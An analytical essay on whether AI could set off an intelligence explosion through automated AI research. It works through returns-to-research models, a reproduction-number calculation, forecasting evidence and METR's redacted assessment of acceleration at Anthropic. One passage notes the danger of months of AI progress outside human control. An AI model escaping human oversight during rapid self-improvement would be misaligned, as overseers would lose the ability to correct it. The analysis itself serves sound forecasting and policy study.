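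He accepts that the tasks differ, so these comparisons are not like for like. The 15-minute figure may also be sensitive to small gains in reliability. If models fail one in seven of even the shortest tasks, their success rate starts only just above 80%, and a slight improvement could lengthen the horizon a great deal. Still, figures from Anthropic give his interpretation some support. The company's AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of internal research tasks but completes none with full autonomy.

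Running more AI does not necessarily solve the problem. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Some gap is expected because experiments also need computing power and planning, but this one is very large.

Naam makes a similar point about teams of AI agents. OpenAI ran about 10,000 of them for 88 hours to produce its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. We can't tell from the size of the team how much the last few thousand agents contributed. In the experiments Naam reviews, adding agents speeds up work but does much less to make harder problems solvable. He admits that the data are thin, and his curves for a billion agents extend far beyond any experiment.

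### How many abilities make up intelligence

Hanson's doubts would remain even if the feedback loop were strong enough. In November 2026, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compared AI with a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics. Giving the best students the most important jobs might work well, because people who learn mathematics easily tend to learn other difficult things too. But the country would not get rich by selling mathematical advice, because the world buys little of it and mathematical skill does too little for productivity in other professions.

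Whether AI is in the same position depends on what makes some people cleverer than others. Clever people may have a few general abilities that help them learn anything, and an AI with those abilities could pick up one occupation after another. Hanson suspects instead that clever people have better brain hardware, which lets them apply the same large inherited stock of particular skills faster and more reliably. If so, AI developers would have to build up that stock field by field. Even if AI improved explosively at mathematics and coding, he would expect it to take decades to spread through much of the world economy.

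Recent progress has been uneven. In July, the economist Noah Smith noted on his blog Noahpinion that AI had disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, while long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than a decade earlier. Few people expected AI to affect mathematicians before truck drivers. But employment is a poor measure of AI's ability, because even a capable driving system needs vehicles, customers and permission to use the road.

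The strongest reply to Hanson is that the methods behind these successes have already carried over to other tasks many times. Smith, in a later post on Noahpinion, quotes Dwarkesh Patel's argument that in every field where AI can practise thousands of times and a computer can check the answers, it has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. Models that had learned to predict text also turned out to be useful for essays, computer programs and customer support, so companies did not need a separate invention for each.

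This reply shows that a training method can move between fields, but Hanson doubts that a system trained in one field will be good at the next without much further work. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains what that work involves. Developers build virtual environments, similar to video games, in which an AI acts and earns points for good results. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, mastered chess this way in four hours. Coding suits the method because programs are easy to check and AI companies already employ coding experts. Other fields need their own environments and ways to score results.

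The disagreement is therefore partly about how hard it is to add a field. Patel expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more environments than exist now. If they do, it would hardly matter how many separate abilities make up intelligence. Some optimists go further and expect AI to discover how to learn as efficiently as people do, so that each new field would need only a little real-world data. According to Transformer, this will probably require new approaches. More environments would also be of little help with work that nobody knows how to score. Hanson notes that attempts to use physics simulations for physical tasks have brought only limited gains so far.

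### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they expect it to affect the economy through the same slow process as earlier technologies. They still think it could matter as much as the industrial revolution. Kalish writes in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that they do not necessarily rule out superintelligence, but reject forecasts that it will arrive within a few years.

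Narayanan returned to the argument in a July 2026 talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. The transcript, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), divides the process into four stages and uses software engineering as the example.

| Stage | Software engineering |
|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | AI models improve rapidly |
| Products and applications | Companies turn the models into coding agents that programmers can use |
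| Early adoption | Programmers experiment, then learn more disciplined ways of working with agents |
| Adaptation | Firms reorganise. Customers might, for example, start making their own software instead of buying it |

Adaptation is the slowest stage. Narayanan expects it to take decades and says it has not really started, even in software. He compares it with the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric power source and left everything else in place, but this did not work well. The benefits came after they learned to deliver power wherever they needed it and to arrange the building around an assembly line. That took 40 years and required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers.

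A delay of that length would change what a twofold to fivefold gain means. Spread over 40 years, a twofold rise in productivity is ordinary growth of 1.7% a year. A fivefold rise is 4.1% a year, which is impressive but well below the 17.5% a year needed to achieve it in ten years.

The history of electricity also gives reason to expect faster growth. Smith cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines which suggests that once a technology becomes worth adopting in a particular place, the transition there is short and productivity rises quickly. The 40 years may therefore have consisted of many short transitions at different times. If AI became worth adopting in many industries at once, their transitions could overlap, and the whole process would take less time.

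Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, debated Kapoor in May 2025. As Kalish recounts, Kapoor expected people to keep an important role in checking AI's work, while Lifland thought this would last only until AI became better at checking too. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments also create special economic zones to get around some of the usual obstacles. Lifland nonetheless accepted Kapoor's slower forecast as plausible.

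Narayanan conceded in Seoul that his framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and that recursive self-improvement could cause one. He still thinks that no single laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. But because the framework describes a world in which an intelligence explosion has not happened, it cannot count as evidence against one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, in a passage that Noahpinion quotes, that people already perform close to the limit in many tasks because the outcomes are partly random. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections.

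Tests of this prediction are under way. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI forecasters by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. This fits a human-level limit, but it also fits continued AI improvement that has only just reached the professionals' level. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best people at about 70%.

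### What surveyed experts expect

Surveys of experts give some support to slower timelines. The most detailed recent results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (forecasters with an unusually good record) about artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Its definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The benchmark is human performance in 2025, and running the system must cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

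The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date therefore applies only if AGI arrives this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an even chance only by the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate answers.

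Even if AGI arrives late, AI could change the economy greatly before then. A system that did most office work would still not count as AGI if it failed in one profession. On average, the same experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will be as important as electricity, and a further 35% chance that it will be more important.

Their record also suggests they may be too cautious. The institute asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success on METR's benchmark by the end of 2026. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

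The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* acknowledges that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd says that he underestimated progress too.

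Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts were about right on two of five benchmarks and fairly close on two more. On the fifth, the cybersecurity test Cybench, they were 20 percentage points too low.

These errors are a reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than the panel does, but they do not show how much earlier. Benchmarks mostly cover tasks that a computer can grade, while the institute's definition of AGI includes every office profession.

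### When steady progress looks like an explosion

Smith thinks the dispute may matter less than it seems to. He writes on Noahpinion that AI went from failing at addition to solving problems that had defeated every mathematician in about three years, and nobody calls that an intelligence explosion. If progress merely continues at this rate, AI will exceed human ability in most fields within a fairly small number of years, which could look much the same as an explosion to the people living through it.

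Chan and colleagues' calculation shows how far this is true. It assumes that each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the last. The table compares it with a path on which every doubling takes four and a half months, as it does now.

| Time since AI took over the research | Efficiency gain at a steady pace | Efficiency gain at an accelerating pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.5x | 2.6x |
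| 12 months | 6.3x | 13x |
| Just over 17 months | 14x | 512x |

For the first six months, nobody could reliably tell the two paths apart. After a year the gap would be twofold, which might still be hard to measure from outside the company, but five months later it would be enormous. Smith is therefore right about the early stages, when governments would most want to know which path they were on.

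Hanson is less convincing about the consequences. On the steady path, a company six months ahead of a rival has software about 2.5 times as efficient. At the end of the accelerating path, the same lead makes its software more than 50 times as efficient. Hanson thinks a world where many firms sell similar abilities is much safer than one where a single AI is far better than the rest at military and security work. An explosion could turn the first world into the second even if no one started with a large lead.

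Economic statistics might not settle the matter either. Smith points out that steady progress in AI need not produce steady growth in output, because firms adopt a technology when it becomes useful enough to them. Output could therefore jump during steady progress in AI, or barely change during rapid progress.

### What would refute each view

Christiano's continuity argument would be wrong if a system far beyond human ability appeared when nothing nearly as capable had existed a year or two earlier. His economic prediction could fail even without such a jump, because a takeoff made of small steps in capability can still be fast by his test.

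Naam writes that he "could be wrong" and that conceptual breakthroughs or better ways of dividing research among many agents could change the outcome. If OpenAI's models began to complete real research tasks of the same length as those on METR's benchmark, he would lose his main evidence. His case would be weaker still if AI research kept speeding up without ever larger increases in computing power and money.

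Hanson's view would be hard to defend if a system trained mostly on mathematics and code reached a professional standard in, say, accounting or logistics with little further development. He also argues that economists would expect programmers' total wages to rise if AI had made them much more productive, and he sees no noticeable rise. A reader of Overcoming Bias replied that employers have known about the benefits for a year at most and have not yet been through one annual review or hiring plan. That reply is fair in 2026 but will be weaker in 2028. Higher pay for programmers would show only that AI helps with programming, and Hanson's main claim is about everything else.

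A clear and lasting AI advantage over teams of professional forecasters would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about human limits. Their claim that adaptation takes decades is harder to test, because they allow that it would not hold if there were a discontinuity in AI progress. Software is the fairest test, since adoption began early there. If most software firms had reorganised themselves around AI by 2030 without such a discontinuity, the claim would be hard to maintain.

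## Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

Naam's claim that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger only makes sense if somebody can measure the loop's strength. Economists do this by comparing two effects. Better AI increases the amount of research, but each discovery tends to make the next one harder. If the first effect is larger, progress speeds up by itself, but if the second is larger, progress slows down unless companies keep adding people, chips and money.

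### A model with one unknown

The simplest model tracks software efficiency, *A*. When *A* doubles, a company can train an equally capable AI system with half the computing power. The model assumes that it can also run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already has. The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times *A* doubles when cumulative research input (all the research done so far) doubles. This gives the equation

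growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R* ÷ *A*^(1/*r*)

where *R* is current research input and *k* is a constant. Dividing by *A*^(1/*r*) represents ideas getting harder to find. While people do the research, *R* depends on hiring, so growth slows unless the workforce keeps expanding.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, which means the full cycle that Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes, from formulating research questions to testing and refining new systems. If the number of chips stays fixed, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes

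growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(1 − 1/*r*)

The exponent is positive only if *r* is above 1, in which case growth speeds up as *A* rises. If *r* is below 1, growth slows, even though AI is still improving its successors.

Suppose the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling needs about 2.7 times as much research as the one before, but the AI workforce has only doubled, so each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. At *r* = 1.4, each doubling needs only about 1.6 times as much research, so the doubled workforce finishes it in about 18% less time. The table shows the total number of months needed to reach each level of efficiency.

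| Gain in efficiency | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4x | 28 | 24 | 22 |
| 16x | 79 | 48 | 37 |
| 256x | 339 | 96 | 53 |

At *r* = 1.4, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 67 months. Chan and colleagues assumed that each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, which corresponds to an *r* of about 1.7 in this version of the model.

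Ideas get harder to find in all three columns, so evidence that this happens in practice cannot settle the question. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, a steep fall in productivity per researcher. But density doubled roughly every two years, or about 20 times over four decades, while the number of researchers doubled only a little more than four times. When both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research, so *r* for chip density was around 5. This did not lead to an explosion because the research was being done by people rather than by the chips themselves.

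An article in Asterisk magazine challenges the wider claim, arguing that researchers still produce valuable innovations at historical rates but markets have become worse at turning them into productivity. If so, figures for the whole economy understate the returns to research. Either way, they would be a poor guide to AI software, which has its own rate of progress.

### Why no real process reaches infinity

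Shortly before the 67 months are up, doublings in the model take a day, then a second, then a millionth of a second. No company could design, train and start using a new system that quickly. The model produces such short doubling times only because it treats improvement as continuous.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, August 2026), Ord works out what changes when improvement happens in steps. His main variable is the generation time, which is how long one round of the feedback loop takes. If no round can take less than some minimum time, AI can complete only a limited number of rounds before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date, however large the gains are.

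Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if generation times shrink quickly enough. If successive generations take ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, and so on, their times add up to one year, and even a small fixed gain per generation would carry capability to infinity within that year. If they take 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, the times still shrink but their total grows without limit, so no gain per generation would be large enough to make capability infinite by a fixed date.

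This allows growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. In Ord's example, a measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued for a year, the measure would reach about 310 times its starting level. Once each round takes time, a rising growth rate normally stays finite, whereas in the simple model it always leads to infinity at a fixed date.

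Ord expects self-accelerating AI research to start at the pace of human research, then speed up as automation shortens the research loop. When the loop can't get any shorter, he expects progress to settle into a new and much faster exponential, then level off as AI approaches a limit on what its hardware, algorithms or training data allow.

A minimum generation time makes a large difference in the *r* = 1.4 example. Suppose a new model takes at least three months to train and each model brings at most one doubling. The eighth doubling takes three months, so progress would follow the original path for 53 months and then continue at a steady four doublings a year. By month 67, efficiency would have risen about 6,000-fold instead of to infinity. A few months without human control at that speed could still be dangerous. Ord makes the same point about a constant tenfold speed-up, which would bring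 a decade of human-only progress every year without an explosion.

Ord's result also limits what measurements can prove. Returns above 1 today are evidence for an explosion, but they might fall later, and returns below 1 might rise. Near the borderline, small differences lead to very different futures, and measurements of AI ability are rough. He therefore suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main stages of training.

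### Computing power and unfinished automation

Besides training time, the simple model omits the computing power that AI researchers need to test their ideas. Suppose a project takes a week of thinking and a week of running experiments. An AI that thinks ten times as fast would cut the total from two weeks to 1.1, making research about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant thinking would make it only twice as fast, because the experiments would still take a week.

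Experiments already account for most of the computing power that companies use for research and development. Epoch AI estimates that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, while the final training runs of its models took 10%. This large share doesn't prove that experiments are a weak link, because better researchers would need less computing power for each discovery if they could choose more informative experiments or run smaller ones.

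Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether companies can replace computing power with research labour by looking at how they responded when the relative prices of the two changed. One version of their estimate suggests that the two are complements, meaning more of one is of little use without more of the other. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, regard the findings as inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments must grow along with the models that companies train.

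Some algorithms may also bring their full benefit only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. If compute stays at 10 units, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 does nothing until the company gets more chips. Past progress seems to have been faster for large models than for small ones. But companies may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected more chips, and automated researchers without that prospect might look for different methods.

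Incomplete automation has a similar effect. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a result by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Growth accelerates without limit if machines can do every part of invention, but stays steady if people still have to do some sufficiently important part. If that part makes up a tenth of the original work, automating everything else makes research at most ten times as fast. This one-time gain would be dramatic, but it would not lead to further acceleration.

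Some parts of AI development are likely to be much easier to automate than others. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggest that AI agents will do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, because they can try many ideas with little compute. They expect agents to have more trouble improving pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Testing whether a change to pretraining works in a large model takes a lot of compute, so choosing what to try may require deep thought.

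The result could be a "growth spurt", as Cunningham and colleagues call it. Suppose an AI system needs two processes that use the same amount of computing power, and agents cut the computing power used by one of them to a hundredth. Total use falls from 2 units to 1.01, so the system becomes about twice as efficient, and further work on the same process saves almost nothing. Other improvements have a ceiling. If a piece of low-level software already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, a perfect version can be at most twice as fast.

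Training data might also be a limit, though researchers disagree about how serious it is. Some argue that most algorithmic progress has really been progress in data. Others find that better algorithms mostly let companies get more from the data they have, which would make data less likely to hold them back.

The simple model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats better software only as more AI researchers of the same ability, whereas real progress would also make each one more intelligent. Ord therefore regards this kind of model as something like a lower bound. But nobody has a good measure of how much more research a smarter researcher produces, and that uncertainty is central to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation.

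### The reproduction number of AI research

The simple model assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research input. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with a chain of effects that companies could measure. More efficient software produces more capable AI, which adds to research effort, which improves the software again. The strength of each link is an elasticity, or the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the links gives the strength of the whole loop:

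returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

The product works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the number of people each infected person infects. If it is above 1, each round of improvement causes a larger one, and if it is below 1, the rounds shrink toward zero. In the simple model, the last two links multiply to 1, so the product depends only on *r*.

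Cunningham and colleagues call growth above this threshold a "self-sustaining acceleration", because it continues without any increase in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They keep the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that would reach infinity in finite time. They add that a loop can be above the threshold for a while and then fall below it, as in a growth spurt.

For the first link, they assume that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes *r* about 1. For the third, they use Epoch AI's data on how scores on its capabilities index, the ECI, rise with computing power. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With *r* at 1, the loop can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, a gain of about 15% per point.

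There is almost no direct evidence on the middle link, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clearly established benefit for engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. Even if that figure were right, research effort would have doubled twice in 16 points, or once every 8. That is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% needed.

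These figures give a reproduction number of about 0.56. At that level, the loop cannot sustain itself, but it amplifies human research effort. If a company raised its research effort by 1% through new hires, the first round of better AI would eventually add another 0.56%, the next about 0.32%, and so on, bringing the total increase to around 2.3%. AI could therefore contribute substantially to its own progress without an explosion.

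AI research could sustain its own acceleration with only some kinds of ability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect economic output. Narrow capabilities could accelerate alone, and the gains would probably spread to other work that computers can check, such as mathematics and programming. Research in fields where results are harder to check might continue at its old pace. This separation may not last, because an AI system that became extremely good at narrow work could also discover a method of learning that made it better at everything else.

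This distinction affects which measurements are useful. METR's time horizon, for instance, could in principle become infinite if an AI system never failed at a task of the relevant kind. Ord points out that the same system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from little data.

### Estimates of the returns to research

The value *r* = 1 is rough, and Cunningham and colleagues give no error range for it, but they collect several published estimates of how fast software efficiency has improved. The table converts these estimates into values of *r* by assuming, as they do, that research effort triples each year. The last two columns give the reproduction number for an uplift of 4x, which Anthropic's staff reported, and of 2x, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers.

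| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied *r* | Reproduction number at 4x uplift | Reproduction number at 2x uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 2.5x (pretraining, leading models) | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3x (pretraining, used in the calibration) | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5x (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10x (all stages of development) | 2.10 | 1.18 | 0.59 |

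Nine of the ten results are below 1. The exception combines the fastest estimate of software progress with an uplift that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. But the implied values of *r* range from well below 1 to more than 2, so the data on software progress alone are consistent with either a fizzle or an explosion.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Pretraining is only one stage of development, and later stages may have improved faster. Since 2024, companies have also published little about the computing power used to develop their models, which makes it hard to separate recent efficiency gains from gains due to more chips.

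Research effort is also hard to measure. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown twofold to threefold a year, but they include people who do no research. If total research effort had only doubled each year, the same tripling of efficiency would imply an *r* of 1.6 and a reproduction number of 0.89 at a 4x uplift. Effort may now be growing much faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If software progress did not speed up in proportion, *r* would be lower than the older figures suggest.

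### Naam's calculation and the replies

Naam uses Cunningham and colleagues' model to illustrate the strength of the loop, but his conclusion is more pessimistic than theirs. Their reproduction number of 0.56 means the loop would have to be 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam says it would have to be five to ten times as strong, which implies a reproduction number between 0.1 and 0.2.

The share of research that the reported uplift applies to could explain most of the gap. Making engineers four times as productive does not quadruple research effort if much of that effort consists of experiments. Researchers' salaries have made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If AI raises only that third, a 4x uplift gives a reproduction number of 0.19, and a 2x uplift gives 0.09. The loop would then have to be 5 to 11 times as strong to reach 1, which is almost exactly Naam's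 range.

That calculation may be too pessimistic. It assumes that each input keeps the same share of spending and that better AI doesn't improve the choice of experiments. Anthropic has tested its models on choices of this kind that its researchers had faced. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models released in 2025. If AI can choose experiments better than people can, the same computing power will produce more progress.

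A second reply is that an average over 16 ECI points is a poor guide to the latest ones. If research effort doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average gain would still be about 9% per point, but the last four would each add about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, noting that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

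Naam could answer that running more AI brings diminishing returns. In the few experiments with agent teams that Naam reviewed, the gains on hard problems were far smaller than models of an intelligence explosion usually assume. The value of *r* comes from a period when companies mostly added people. If a million copies of one AI system duplicate each other's ideas more than a million different people would, that value is too high for an automated workforce.

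Naam's estimate therefore reasonably describes a loop in which AI mainly speeds up the human part of research. It is less convincing as a forecast, because the reproduction number would rise quickly if AI also began to replace human work and make better use of experiments.

### The cost of each step

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but show that research spending has grown so much that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They also estimate a model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

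Companies might run out of money, electricity or permission to build before AI could take over the research. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls about 13-fold each year. But the cost of training the leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, if a leading model cost $1 billion to train, one four years later would cost about $150 billion, and one a year after that about $525 billion. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

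The feedback loop can be strong enough to sustain acceleration even when each step of progress takes more resources than the last. When *r* is 1.4, for example, ideas still become harder to find, but progress accelerates because the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The increase in resources per step also depends on how progress is measured. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, each extra ECI point takes about 17% more effective compute than the one before, even if researchers are as productive as ever.

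Garicano and Imas's argument is stronger as a warning about interpreting past progress. If most of the recent acceleration came from buying more chips, it could end when spending stops growing. *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that critics raised this objection to METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic. They observed that the company's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

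The best reply is that better AI helps to pay for the chips. Cunningham and colleagues' model adds economic loops to the software loop. In these, more capable AI earns more money, which buys computing power and data. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, the economic loops would need to supply the remaining 0.44 for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. They could do so through a single company's revenue, long before AI visibly affected national output.

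Revenue at AI companies has typically grown about threefold a year, though investors still finance much of their spending. The economic loops are also slower than the software loop, because companies have to use the money to build factories, power stations and chips before it helps. An acceleration that depended on the economic loops would probably look more like gradual growth for its first few years than a takeoff within months.

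Companies could narrow the disagreement without revealing how their models work. Cunningham and colleagues would most like them to give randomly chosen research teams more staff or more computing power and compare the results. Since that is expensive, they suggest instead asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers would bring most of the benefit of doubling both, automated researchers could greatly speed up progress on existing chips. If it would bring almost none of that benefit, even millions of automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

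## Whether AI progress is already accelerating

In August 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to much of the internal data that could show whether its research is speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concludes that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Other recent measurements show that progress is steady, or that AI systems still can't do research alone.

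### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to examine whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the information they received included benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, counts of code written and figures on training compute. They also interviewed about 15 employees, within an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

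The main measure of progress was the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's benchmark-based capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The confidence interval covers only one way of analysing the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other analyses of the benchmarks give factors from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the METR researchers on the project settled on a factor of about 2 compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but they had considerable doubts and disagreed with each other.

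Anthropic had already published lower estimates in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. The table shows them beside METR's figures.

| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, October | About 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
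| METR's range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku because METR included newer, unreleased models. The estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 come from the same company's models, so they are closer to one estimate updated twice than to three independent results.

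The factor also depends on the baseline, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace were 20% higher than its measured pace in those years, the factor would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

### Why well-specified tasks can mislead

The AECI mostly covers tasks whose answers software or a language model can grade. In the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani contrast these with "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Scores on easily graded tasks may improve faster than a system's usefulness in ordinary research, as Naam argues about benchmarks in general.

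The index can also understate progress. METR saw evidence that growth in the AECI had sometimes lagged behind growth in real-world effects. Gains in reliability could cause this. If a system's test score rises by only about ten points, from 90% to 99.9%, its failures drop from one task in ten to one in a thousand. People may then need to check only a sample of its work instead of all of it, which would save a great deal of labour.

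An index with more software tests could also show a different pace of progress for the same models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's models do better on software tests, and worse on mathematics, than their overall scores would suggest. Software tests are more relevant than mathematics tests for judging whether AI can speed up AI research, but neither measures whether a system can choose a good research question.

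### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

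ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a response from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He also says the information is commercially sensitive.

Both reasons are plausible, but as METR says, readers still have to trust it more than they should need to. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the report appeared, so it had a financial interest in how investors saw its progress. METR doesn't accept payment for its work, but the companies it evaluates give it free access to their models.

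METR's conclusion is more convincing because its researchers had not expected it. They had thought a clear acceleration unlikely, because discoveries get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power, but they changed their minds after seeing confidential evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside METR, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. However, METR's staff said that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

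### Computing power or AI

Anthropic's models might have improved faster because the company was buying chips faster. To test this, METR needed to know whether training compute had started growing faster. If training compute had tripled every year both before and after October 2025, it would have contributed about the same yearly gain in both periods and could not explain the acceleration. After examining Anthropic's figures, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

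METR ruled out training compute only as the cause of the change in pace, so training compute may still account for much of Anthropic's total progress. The finding also does not cover the computing power that companies use for experiments and for running AI agents. Anthropic's overall spending on computing power could therefore have grown faster than its models' capabilities, as critics observed, without contradicting METR's finding.

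METR's researchers guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the increase and everything else supplies 0.2, so without AI Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace. The 80% is a share of the extra speed, so it does not mean that AI does 80% of the research.

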